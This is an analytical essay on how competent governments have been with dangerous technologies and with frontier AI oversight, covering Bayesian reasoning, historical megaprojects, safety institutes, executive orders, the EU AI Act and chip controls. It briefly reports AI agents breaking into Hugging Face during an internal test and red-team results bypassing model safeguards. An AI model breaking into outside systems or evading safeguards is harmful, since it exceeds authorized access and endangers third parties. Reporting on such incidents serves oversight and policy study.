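Suppose someone starts with even odds that governments will handle AI adequately. They think that governments able to handle AI would still have had a 0.6 chance of failing in the pandemic, perhaps because the two tasks need different skills. Governments unable to handle AI would have had a 0.9 chance of failing. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, then yields

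0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40.

The failure lowers their estimate from 50% to 40%. Someone closer to Soares might say that any government able to handle AI would very likely have managed a pandemic, and so lower the chance that such a government would have failed from 0.6 to 0.2. Their estimate then falls to about 18% (0.10 / 0.55). The numbers are invented, but two people who agree about everything that happened in 2020 can still draw very different conclusions in this way, because they disagree about how closely handling a pandemic is related to handling AI.

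The difference could change which strategy they prefer. With the figures from the first section's example, a 40% chance of competent government favours regulation, while an 18% chance favours relying on companies.

Someone who thinks the tasks are closely related must also give more weight to successes. Had governments done well, the person who used 0.6 should have raised their estimate to 80%, and the person who used 0.2 should have raised it to 89%. The pandemic included both failures and successes, so the conclusion depends heavily on which part someone treats as the test. Regulating AI models may be more like approving diagnostic tests, which the US did badly, while a national AI project may be more like Warp Speed.

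The same leaders and agencies were responsible for many of these errors, so each additional error adds less evidence than the first. If the person who used 0.6 counted the test kits, the shortage of masks and the late lockdowns as three independent failures, their estimate would fall too far, to about 23% instead of 40%.

The starting estimate also matters. Someone who gave governments only a 10% chance before the pandemic would drop to about 7% with the 0.6 figure, or about 2% with the 0.2 figure, but their confidence in governments would already have been low.

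## How governments performed with earlier technologies

Building a technology, operating it safely, regulating the companies that sell it and keeping it secret are different tasks, and governments have done much better at some than at others. Yet many people base their starting estimate of government competence on a few famous projects. Supporters of a national AI project cite the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon landings, while sceptics cite HealthCare.gov, the US insurance website that broke down on its first day.

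### Building the atomic bomb

The US government took more than two years to begin a serious effort to build an atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make "extremely powerful bombs" and that Germany seemed to be working on them. Roosevelt heard the argument in October and set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. Its first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000 for research at Columbia University. According to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*, its members were willing to proceed only on a small scale, "a step or two at a time".

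In mid-1941 the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists advising the British government, concluded that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, which could be ready in two years. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, put the British reports in his safe and did not show them to his committee, according to the Nuclear Museum. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew to Washington to find out why nobody had replied, then took the news to other scientists. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) reports that Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime research, had meanwhile received a draft through an office in London, so the findings reached him without going through Briggs.

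Bush reported directly to the president and could get decisions that Briggs could not. Roosevelt gave tentative approval for a bomb in January 1942, six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Army took over construction that summer, General Leslie Groves took command in September, and the first test succeeded in July 1945.

Roosevelt was first briefed 69 months before the first atomic bomb test, and he took 27 of those months to give even tentative approval. The delay did little harm, because Germany was barely closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the start. If AI advances as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, a 27-month delay would do far more harm than it did in the 1940s.

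The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009). That was about 15 times an early estimate of $148 million, though the estimate covered only the years to 1944. Nobody knew which method of making bomb fuel would work, so the government paid for several at once. Companies such as DuPont built and ran the plants. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department almost unlimited money for a project they knew nothing about. Funding it this way helped the project move quickly, but it is a poor model for anyone who worries that officials would abuse their control of AI.

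The Manhattan Project continued after its original purpose disappeared. By the end of 1944, an Allied intelligence mission had found that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Los Alamos laboratory as a matter of conscience. This precedent is discouraging for Aschenbrenner's plan, which depends on a national project that would pause when safety required it.

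### Apollo and energy research

In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the moon before the decade ended, and warned of "very heavy costs". Astronauts landed in July 1969. Stine puts the programme's cost at about $98 billion in 2008 dollars, and the programme took 2.2% of federal spending at its peak. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a test on the launch pad. NASA, the US space agency, redesigned the capsule and flew a crew in it 21 months after the fire.

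Money alone does not explain this success. Stine compares Apollo with federal research on energy technology, which cost $118 billion over 35 years and is generally considered less successful. After the 1973 oil crisis, the government wanted secure, cheap and clean energy, but these goals sometimes conflicted. The government was also the customer for its bombs and moon rockets, whereas the new energy technology had to appeal to private buyers. Congress created a corporation to support synthetic fuels in 1980, but it closed in 1986, partly because oil had become cheap again.

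NASA is now trying to return to the moon on a smaller budget. The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* projects that NASA will have spent roughly $105 billion on Artemis between 2017 and the programme's first landing in 2028. The society, which counts Apollo's costs more broadly than Stine does, says this is a fraction of what Apollo cost and thinks the difference helps explain why Artemis is taking longer. NASA's record in the 1960s is therefore a weak guide even to what NASA can do today.

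### The failure and repair of HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov had a fixed deadline, but its funding was uncertain, its requirements kept changing and nobody was clearly in charge. The US health department's inspector general interviewed 86 people about what went wrong (HHS OIG, 2017). Seven people held one director's post during the five years the review covered. Staff at the agency responsible, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, resisted bad news and never seriously considered delaying the launch. The agency had awarded 60 contracts to 33 companies, according to a separate review by the inspector general, and tried to coordinate them all itself. The site opened on 1 October 2013, and officials' notes from the next morning recorded six enrolments.

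The same agency repaired the site within two months. It brought in outside engineers, hired a company to coordinate the work, told civil servants and contractors to act as one team, and postponed everything nonessential. The site was working 42% of the time in early November and more than 90% by the end of the month. By the end of the first enrolment period, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan. Meanwhile, the estimated value of the six main contracts had risen from $464 million to $824 million.

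Comparing HealthCare.gov before and after its repair is more informative than comparing it with Apollo, because the agency and the law stayed the same, while HealthCare.gov and Apollo differ in almost everything. The repair suggests that leadership and attention can quickly fix a failing government project. But officials could keep working on the broken website until it ran, and a government that lost control of a superintelligence might not have two months to regain it.

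In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business, rejects the comparison between HealthCare.gov and AI. Lockwood argues that leading AI research takes rare specialists, whom the government cannot attract just by offering more money, and sees national supercomputing as a better precedent. In that field, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation have worked with outside contractors for decades.

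The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed support the case for a government-led AI project in which the state sets the goal and provides the money while companies do much of the building. They offer less support for a project that officials would run from day to day.

### Operating dangerous machines

The strongest evidence that a government can handle a dangerous technology safely comes from the US Navy's nuclear reactors. Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026) report in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* that the Navy had 69 submarines and 12 aircraft carriers powered by nuclear reactors at the end of 2025. Naval Reactors (2025), the office in charge, counted 97 reactors and more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation. According to the Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*,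 no reactor accident on an American vessel has harmed human health or the environment.

These figures come from the government, and much of the evidence from the programme itself. However, Mueller and colleagues report that the Environmental Protection Agency's independent surveys of American harbours agreed with the Navy's.

A record of 7,600 reactor-years without a serious accident still leaves some uncertainty about the risk. If each reactor had a 1 in 2,500 chance of a serious accident each year, the chance of seeing none over that period would be about 5%, so the true risk is probably lower. But with 97 reactors, a risk of 1 in 2,500 would mean a serious accident about every 26 years on average.

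State ownership cannot explain the US Navy's reactor safety record, because the Soviet navy was also state-owned and had fatal reactor accidents. In 1961 a coolant leak on the submarine K-19 exposed the crew to radiation that killed eight men within weeks, and in 1985 an explosion during the refuelling of another submarine killed ten. The American programme differed in its management. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran it for more than 30 years and personally interviewed every officer who wanted to join. A small headquarters still controls the programme's laboratories, shipyards, suppliers and training.

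The US Navy has lost two nuclear submarines, Thresher in 1963 and Scorpion in 1968, with all 228 people on board. Investigators thought flooding had probably caused Thresher's reactor to shut down, which left the crew without the power to surface. After Thresher sank, the Navy introduced a stricter certification programme for its submarines, and has never lost one that met the new standard.

The American armed forces were less careful with nuclear weapons. In 1981 the Defense Department listed 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps to detonation, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. In 1966 four more hydrogen bombs fell after a midair collision over Spain, and the conventional explosives in two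 of them detonated, scattering plutonium over farmland. In 2007 an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the country, and nobody noticed they were missing for about 36 hours.

None of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion, thanks partly to good engineering and partly to luck. Many happened because the Air Force wanted to be ready for a surprise attack. It kept armed bombers in the air around the clock until 1968, when one crashed in Greenland. The Navy also faced Soviet competition, but Rickover had the authority to put safety ahead of a ship's schedule.

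The record of nuclear submarines supports putting dangerous AI in state custody under a single expert authority. But naval reactors have used the same basic design for seventy years, while AI companies replace their best models several times a year. A national AI project racing China might be more like the bomber program than the submarine program.

### Regulating nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974 and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The new commission faced its biggest test in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread their instruments. Most studies have found no effect on the health of people nearby, and no accident at an American nuclear power plant is known to have killed a member of the public through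 radiation.

This safety was expensive. Regulators approved no new power reactors from 1978 until 2012, when they approved four. The owners of the two in South Carolina abandoned them unfinished in 2017. The other two, in Georgia, opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. Regulation was only part of the reason. Utilities had started cancelling orders before Three Mile Island because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they expected, and the company that designed all four reactors went bankrupt during construction. A regulator that prevents reactor accidents may cause more deaths than it prevents if the country burns more coal instead, because coal smoke kills people every year.

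Other countries had different results. France built more than 50 reactors through a state-owned utility. In Japan, a parliamentary commission concluded that the 2011 Fukushima disaster was man-made and that the industry had captured its regulators. Nuclear regulation supports Grace's point that slowing a technology takes less skill than managing it well, because American regulators could prevent disasters but did not find a way to make safe reactors cheap.

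### Certifying the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on manufacturers' employees to do much of the work of certifying aircraft. In March 2017 it approved the 737 MAX, a new version of a Boeing airliner from the 1960s. The new version included software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. One 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia less than five months later, killing 346 people in all.

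The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote, blames Boeing for making faulty assumptions and concealing information. It also accuses the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight", which it attributes to regulatory capture.

In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the MCAS software until after the first crash. It also found that the Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf were not independent enough. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. An early safety analysis assumed that the software could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, but the final version could move it by 2.5 degrees. AI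 regulators could face the same problem whenever a company changes a model after testing it.

The FAA took over the final checks on each new 737 MAX in 2019. In January 2024 a panel blew off one in flight, and the Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the agency's methods for catching production problems were not effective. From September 2025 the FAA and Boeing did the final checks in alternate weeks. Funk's *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (2026) reported that their findings were similar, so the FAA gave the job back to Boeing in July 2026. The FAA's administrator said this would free inspectors to look for defects earlier in production.

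That may be a sensible use of scarce staff. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources 'Insufficient' to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) reported in February that the agency had too few inspectors and too small a travel budget to oversee maintenance at United Airlines properly. By late November the inspector general had opened another audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*.

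Yet the FAA also oversaw one of the safest periods in the history of transport. For almost 16 years after a crash near Buffalo in February 2009, no large US passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person. Airlines operate millions of flights a year, so regulators can learn from many minor incidents before one becomes a disaster. This record supports regulating AI where failures are frequent and survivable. The 737 MAX is the closer precedent for rare catastrophes, and it shows the danger of letting companies certify their own work when the agency overseeing them cannot check it.

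### Keeping secrets

The Manhattan Project's security record is relevant to nationalization because supporters often argue that only a state can protect model weights from other states. The project hid its work from Germany and from most of Congress, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. By then the Soviet Union had several sources inside Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom British security officers had cleared, gave it a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it. Historians often estimate that spying saved Soviet scientists a year or two.

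Researchers have identified four Soviet spies among the several thousand people who worked at Los Alamos, the fourth only in 2019. If one person in 1,000 were a spy, a project with 3,000 staff would have a 95% chance of employing at least one, while a project with 300 would have a 26% chance. This favours Aschenbrenner's idea of moving only a few hundred core researchers to a secure site. But Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and factories after they got the plans, whereas someone who copies model weights has the finished product.

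Modern agencies have lost secrets on a much larger scale. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employment records, disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. These included forms on which applicants for security clearances had listed their debts, drug use and foreign contacts. American officials suspected China. The agency's inspector general had warned about its weak security for years.

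The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, has far better security experts than most government agencies, but it lost control of its own hacking tools. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers started publishing them in August 2016. One tool exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the agency had kept secret. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, but many organizations had not installed it when the WannaCry attack used the tool that May. WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The US government later blamed North Korea. The public still doesn't know how the Shadow Brokers got the tools.

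People hear mainly about the secrets that governments fail to keep. The US Air Force flew the F-117 stealth fighter for seven years before acknowledging in 1988 that it existed, and other secrets may have lasted longer. The known failures still weaken the claim that a state could keep superintelligence from its rivals. But they do not show that AI companies would do better, and company insiders told Harris and Harris that foreign states regularly steal model weights. If neither governments nor companies could protect a superintelligence from theft, the case for halting development before one exists is stronger.

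### How large projects usually turn out

Famous cases are a poor way to estimate how often governments succeed. Suppose governments attempted 50 major projects, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance of at least one success like Apollo would be 99.5%. If each project instead had a 90% chance of success, the chance of at least one failure would also be 99.5%. Finding one example of each therefore reveals very little about the true success rate.

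Even the successes look less typical when compared with similar attempts. Gosling describes wartime research on atomic weapons in the US, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan, and only the American programme produced a bomb before the war ended. That is one success in five, though the other four countries had fewer resources or more urgent uses for them.

It would be fairer to list projects before anyone knows how they will end. In 1994 the Congressional Research Service reviewed 30 large federal science projects. The American Institute of Physics's *CRS Analysis of Federal Big Science Projects* (1994) shows that one of them, a Department of Energy particle accelerator called the B-Factory, was still within its original budget of $293 million. A year earlier Congress had cancelled a much larger accelerator that the department was also responsible for, the Superconducting Super Collider,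 after its estimated cost had more than doubled to over $10 billion.

Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford has collected data on more than 16,000 large projects. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule. The average cost overrun was 1% for solar power, 39% for rail, 73% for information technology and 120% for nuclear power. The cost of the main HealthCare.gov contracts rose by 78%, close to the IT average, partly because the agency added work. The Manhattan Project exceeded its early estimate by far more, but few people call it a failure. For AI safety, a budget overrun would matter much less than a late or defective result.

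Private projects do not clearly turn out better than public ones. In 2011 Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier studied 1,471 IT projects, mostly at public agencies. One in six cost about three times its budget, and the private projects performed about as well as the public ones. Companies can also cancel a bad project without disclosing it, so their failures may be missing from such data.

Flyvbjerg and two colleagues had earlier compared how well different types of owners kept to their budgets on a small number of bridges and tunnels. Ordinary public agencies did about as well as private owners, while state-owned companies did worst. The researchers suspected this was because state-owned companies faced neither public scrutiny nor competition. A nationalized AI company that worked in secret and had no domestic rival would also face neither.

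### What the successes shared

The Manhattan Project after 1942, Apollo, the naval reactor programme and the HealthCare.gov repair had several things in common, and AI safety has only some of them.

| Ingredient | In the successes | In AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | A bomb, a moon landing, a working website | Nobody has an agreed test for a safe superintelligence |
| Money | 0.4% of national output at the peak of both the bomb project and Apollo | Companies have far more than safety agencies do |
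| Expert leadership with authority | Groves, Rickover and the HealthCare.gov repair team | No US official has comparable authority over frontier AI |
| Urgency | War, Soviet successes in space, public humiliation | Strong, but often directed at beating China |

Governments have succeeded before at projects with clear goals, which supports some AI strategies more than others. A race has a clear goal, which is to build the most capable AI before China does. So does a halt, which would allow no training run above a certain size. Regulators who must decide whether a model is safe enough have a vaguer task, closer to energy policy, where aims conflict.

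Money is a bigger obstacle for governments than it was in the 1960s. US output is now roughly $30 trillion a year, so a program on Apollo's scale, at 0.4% of output, would cost about $120 billion a year. That is less than half of the $300 billion that large cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025. A government would need a larger effort than Apollo to outbuild these companies, but inspecting their work would cost a tiny fraction of that sum.

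The list of ingredients has the same weakness as the famous cases, because it comes from projects that worked. Some failures had most of the ingredients too. In 1971 President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which gave the National Cancer Institute more money and made its director a presidential appointee. Some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976, but the US death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. Physicists understood fission in 1942, and NASA's engineers knew how rockets worked in 1961, but nobody in 1971 understood cancer well enough to plan a cure. If aligning a superintelligence is still as poorly understood, a competent government with a clear goal and plenty of money could also fail at it.

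## How governments have performed with AI so far

Governments have overseen frontier AI only since about 2023, so the direct record is much shorter than the record with reactors or airliners. But it shows how governments handle AI itself, while evidence from a bomb project or a website is useful only if that work resembles overseeing AI. The failures in this record have different causes. Better training would fix only a lack of people who understand AI, and a government may also lack the money to hire them, the legal power to act on what they find, or the will to use the power it has.

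### The UK AI Security Institute

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, reported that the responsible department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived that June. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, and by the following May it had more than 30 technical staff, including senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, high for the civil service but far below what leading AI companies pay. By February 2025, when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, its budget was about £66 million a year. It soon had more than 100 technical staff.

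Getting access to models took longer than hiring. At a summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet done so. In November 2024, the institute and its American counterpart published their first joint pre-release test, of a version of Anthropic's Claude, followed by one of OpenAI's o1 in December. The companies later let the institute examine their safeguards too. In 2025, OpenAI said the institute had reported more than a dozen weaknesses in the company's protections against biological misuse.

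The institute also publishes much of what it learns. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems. Models completed about 10% of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. Its testers found a way round the safeguards of every system they examined, but doing so was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get round the protections against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

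Of the four abilities, the institute has mainly shown that a government can learn to see what AI models can do. Companies have kept giving it unreleased models, which suggests that they trust it with secrets. It has had much less chance to make decisions or carry them out, because it works by agreement with the companies and cannot order one to delay a release. If its testers found a model that was too dangerous to release, they could warn the company and ministers, but ministers would need the company's consent or a new law to stop the release.

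### CAISSI, the American testing unit

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the institute access to major models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By autumn 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the president prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

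Under these names, the unit completed more than 40 evaluations by mid-2026, including some of unreleased models. Some of this work was clearly skilled. In 2025 its testers combined two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. That September the unit reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

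It did this with very little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Proposed expansions would give the unit $50–100 million a year or more, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to increase the unit's funding and support.

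The American testing unit's leadership has been less stable than its technical work. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that by October the White House planned to bring in three of the unit's senior officials because coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly. They would work under two White House officials whom Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited in the spring to help manage the unit. President Trump had also just made the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, responsible for coordinating federal AI policy. The testing programme now had a similar problem to HealthCare.gov, which had failed partly because nobody was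 clearly in charge.

The unit also stopped publishing its findings, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. Publishing a finished evaluation takes little money and no new skill or legal power, so someone in authority most likely did not want the results to be public. There can be good reasons for this, such as keeping a hacking method from criminals, but the British institute has published general findings while withholding dangerous details.

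ABC News reports that critics of the move toward the White House fear officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could give the unit more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a president who reads the unit's results may act on them sooner but also has more reason to care what they are. Unless the results were published, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether political pressure had changed them.

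### What Executive Order 14409 has delivered

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order asks companies to give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign in May, asked for 90 days. The order creates no licensing requirement, and companies may refuse.

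The NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and NIST build a classified test of how well a model can hack. The NSA's director then decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the government asks to examine it before the developer shares it with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure and want to repair their software before attackers get similar tools.

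The deadline for designing this framework was 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), and the government more or less met it. On Monday 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would meet the next day to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The official would not describe its contents. Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) reported that week that many details were confidential. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

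In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner (2026) raised these points in *The Many Open Questions* and called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Companies may feel compelled to accept a voluntary request from a government that recently blacklisted an AI company over a contract dispute. If they treat the review as compulsory, the government has gained much of the power of a licensing law without the published criteria and rights of appeal that such a law normally includes.

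The order has produced a framework roughly on time. Two months is fast for three agencies, so this is good evidence that the US government can decide quickly when the president wants it to. But there is not yet evidence that the reviews work, because outsiders cannot check how many models officials have examined, what they found or whether any company changed its plans.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the design because the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, which leaves no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. The federation suggests that research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts, should check the assessments. These centres take no money from AI developers, so companies would not be paying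 their own examiners. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because none currently exist and early access to a powerful model is valuable.

The review also covers only a narrow part of the danger. It measures hacking ability, but not whether a model could escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon. And because it happens shortly before release, it would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test.

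On 29 September, after that attack and other incidents, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). By early November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises.

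In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that Vice President Vance, speaking at the signing, described the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Someone who wants binding rules may think this a bad choice about how much the state should do, but it reveals little about how well American officials would enforce such rules if a president wanted them to.

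### How earlier American orders fared

Two earlier cases show how much leaders' attention affects whether the same bureaucracy follows instructions. In December 2022 Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford published an audit of three federal AI mandates: a 2020 law on AI in government and two executive orders from Trump's first term. They could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of the requirements. One order told agencies to publish plans describing their authority to regulate AI, but 88% of the agencies they examined had not published one. Most of the requirements in the three mandates were for documents, which are far easier to produce than a judgement about whether a model is safe.

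The researchers could count only what agencies had made public, so the true figure may have been somewhat higher. They blamed a lack of leadership and resources more than the difficulty of the work. Agencies had received new duties without new staff, and nobody senior was pressing them to finish.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, was much more ambitious. Stanford researchers counted 150 requirements for more than 50 federal bodies, many with deadlines of between 30 days and a year. The White House tracked them closely and periodically announced that agencies had completed every action due. These were self-assessments, so an outside check is more persuasive. In September 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined 13 requirements on managing AI and hiring people who understood it, and found all of them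 fully implemented. By July 2024 the government had also hired more than 200 AI specialists.

The improvement from under 40% to 13 out of 13 overstates the change, because the auditors looked at a small selection of early tasks, and many of the tasks were to write guidance or set up committees. Still, the agencies, civil service rules and pay scales were much the same as in 2022. The differences were that the president cared, the deadlines were short and someone was checking. Much of the poor performance in the earlier audit was therefore probably because the work was a low priority, not because the agencies were unable to do it.

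Most of Executive Order 14110 was not backed by legislation, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Agencies had shown they could carry out an AI policy quickly, but the policy did not last long enough for anyone to tell whether it made AI safer.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU, by contrast, started with binding law. Its AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risk of catastrophe. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), the Act alone accounts for roughly two-thirds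 of the enforceable AI protections that countries gained between the index's two editions.

The staff and technical documents that the law depends on arrived more slowly. The Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff by 2025, but only some worked on the safety of advanced models. The rest had other work, such as promoting AI in industry. The code of practice, which tells developers how to meet their duties, was due in May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began. Many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the national authorities that would enforce other parts of the Act.

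Late technical standards caused the biggest delay. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. The standards were due in April 2025 but were not ready a year later. The EU then postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

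The problem was partly a lack of skill, because nobody had written such standards before and the committees relied on volunteers, mostly from companies. It was also partly a lack of political will, as companies had lobbied for a pause and several governments had come to worry that regulation was holding Europe back. But postponing rules that nobody yet knows how to follow can also be good administration, and it fits Karnofsky's hope that governments would drop rules that do not work.

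The postponement has a limited effect on catastrophic risk because it did not apply to the duties of general-purpose model developers. The rules it delayed cover uses such as recruitment, where a faulty tool is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The larger uncertainty is whether the AI Office can tell a good safety assessment from a poor one. The Office has legal power that the British institute lacks, but it has published fewer tests.

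### Chip export controls

Since October 2022 the US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls are the closest existing test of the work an international halt would require, because officials must decide which chips matter, track where they go and stop people from moving them.

The first rule restricted only chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China that were nearly as powerful but exchanged data more slowly. Officials had misjudged which technical limit would matter, partly from a lack of skill, and they took a year to decide on a change that closed the gap. In the meantime Chinese companies bought the permitted chips in large numbers, and DeepSeek later said it had trained a leading model on about 2,000 of them.

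Chip smuggling showed that the US government had underfunded enforcement of its export controls on AI chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range suggests that no one knew much about the scale of the smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, although much of the smuggling passed through that region.

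US export controls on advanced chips have had some effect. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's main problem was the ban on these chips, not money. American prosecutors have also brought large cases. On 8 December 2025, they announced that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The same day, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to approved customers in China in return for a 25% share of the revenue for the US government.

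Prosecutors had shown they could enforce a restriction just as the president was relaxing it. A more competent bureau would not have prevented this, because the policy itself had changed. For a halt that might have to last decades, frequent policy changes could be a more serious weakness than a shortage of inspectors, which Congress could fix with a fairly small sum.

### California's lawsuit and the cryptography request

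On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). A court may take years to decide the case.

California took about four months to act, which is quick for a complicated lawsuit. It had unusually good information because METR had already published its investigation. The state's job would have been much harder if it had needed to discover for itself what the agents had done. The case also suggests that a government without a large AI agency can still use its courts. But the suit came after the harm, which is the weakness of relying on liability to prevent catastrophes.

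The NSA intervened two weeks later, before any harm had occurred. In early December The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the NSA. The companies' models had found weaknesses in the methods that protect digital information, and the companies had told the government about them. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause.

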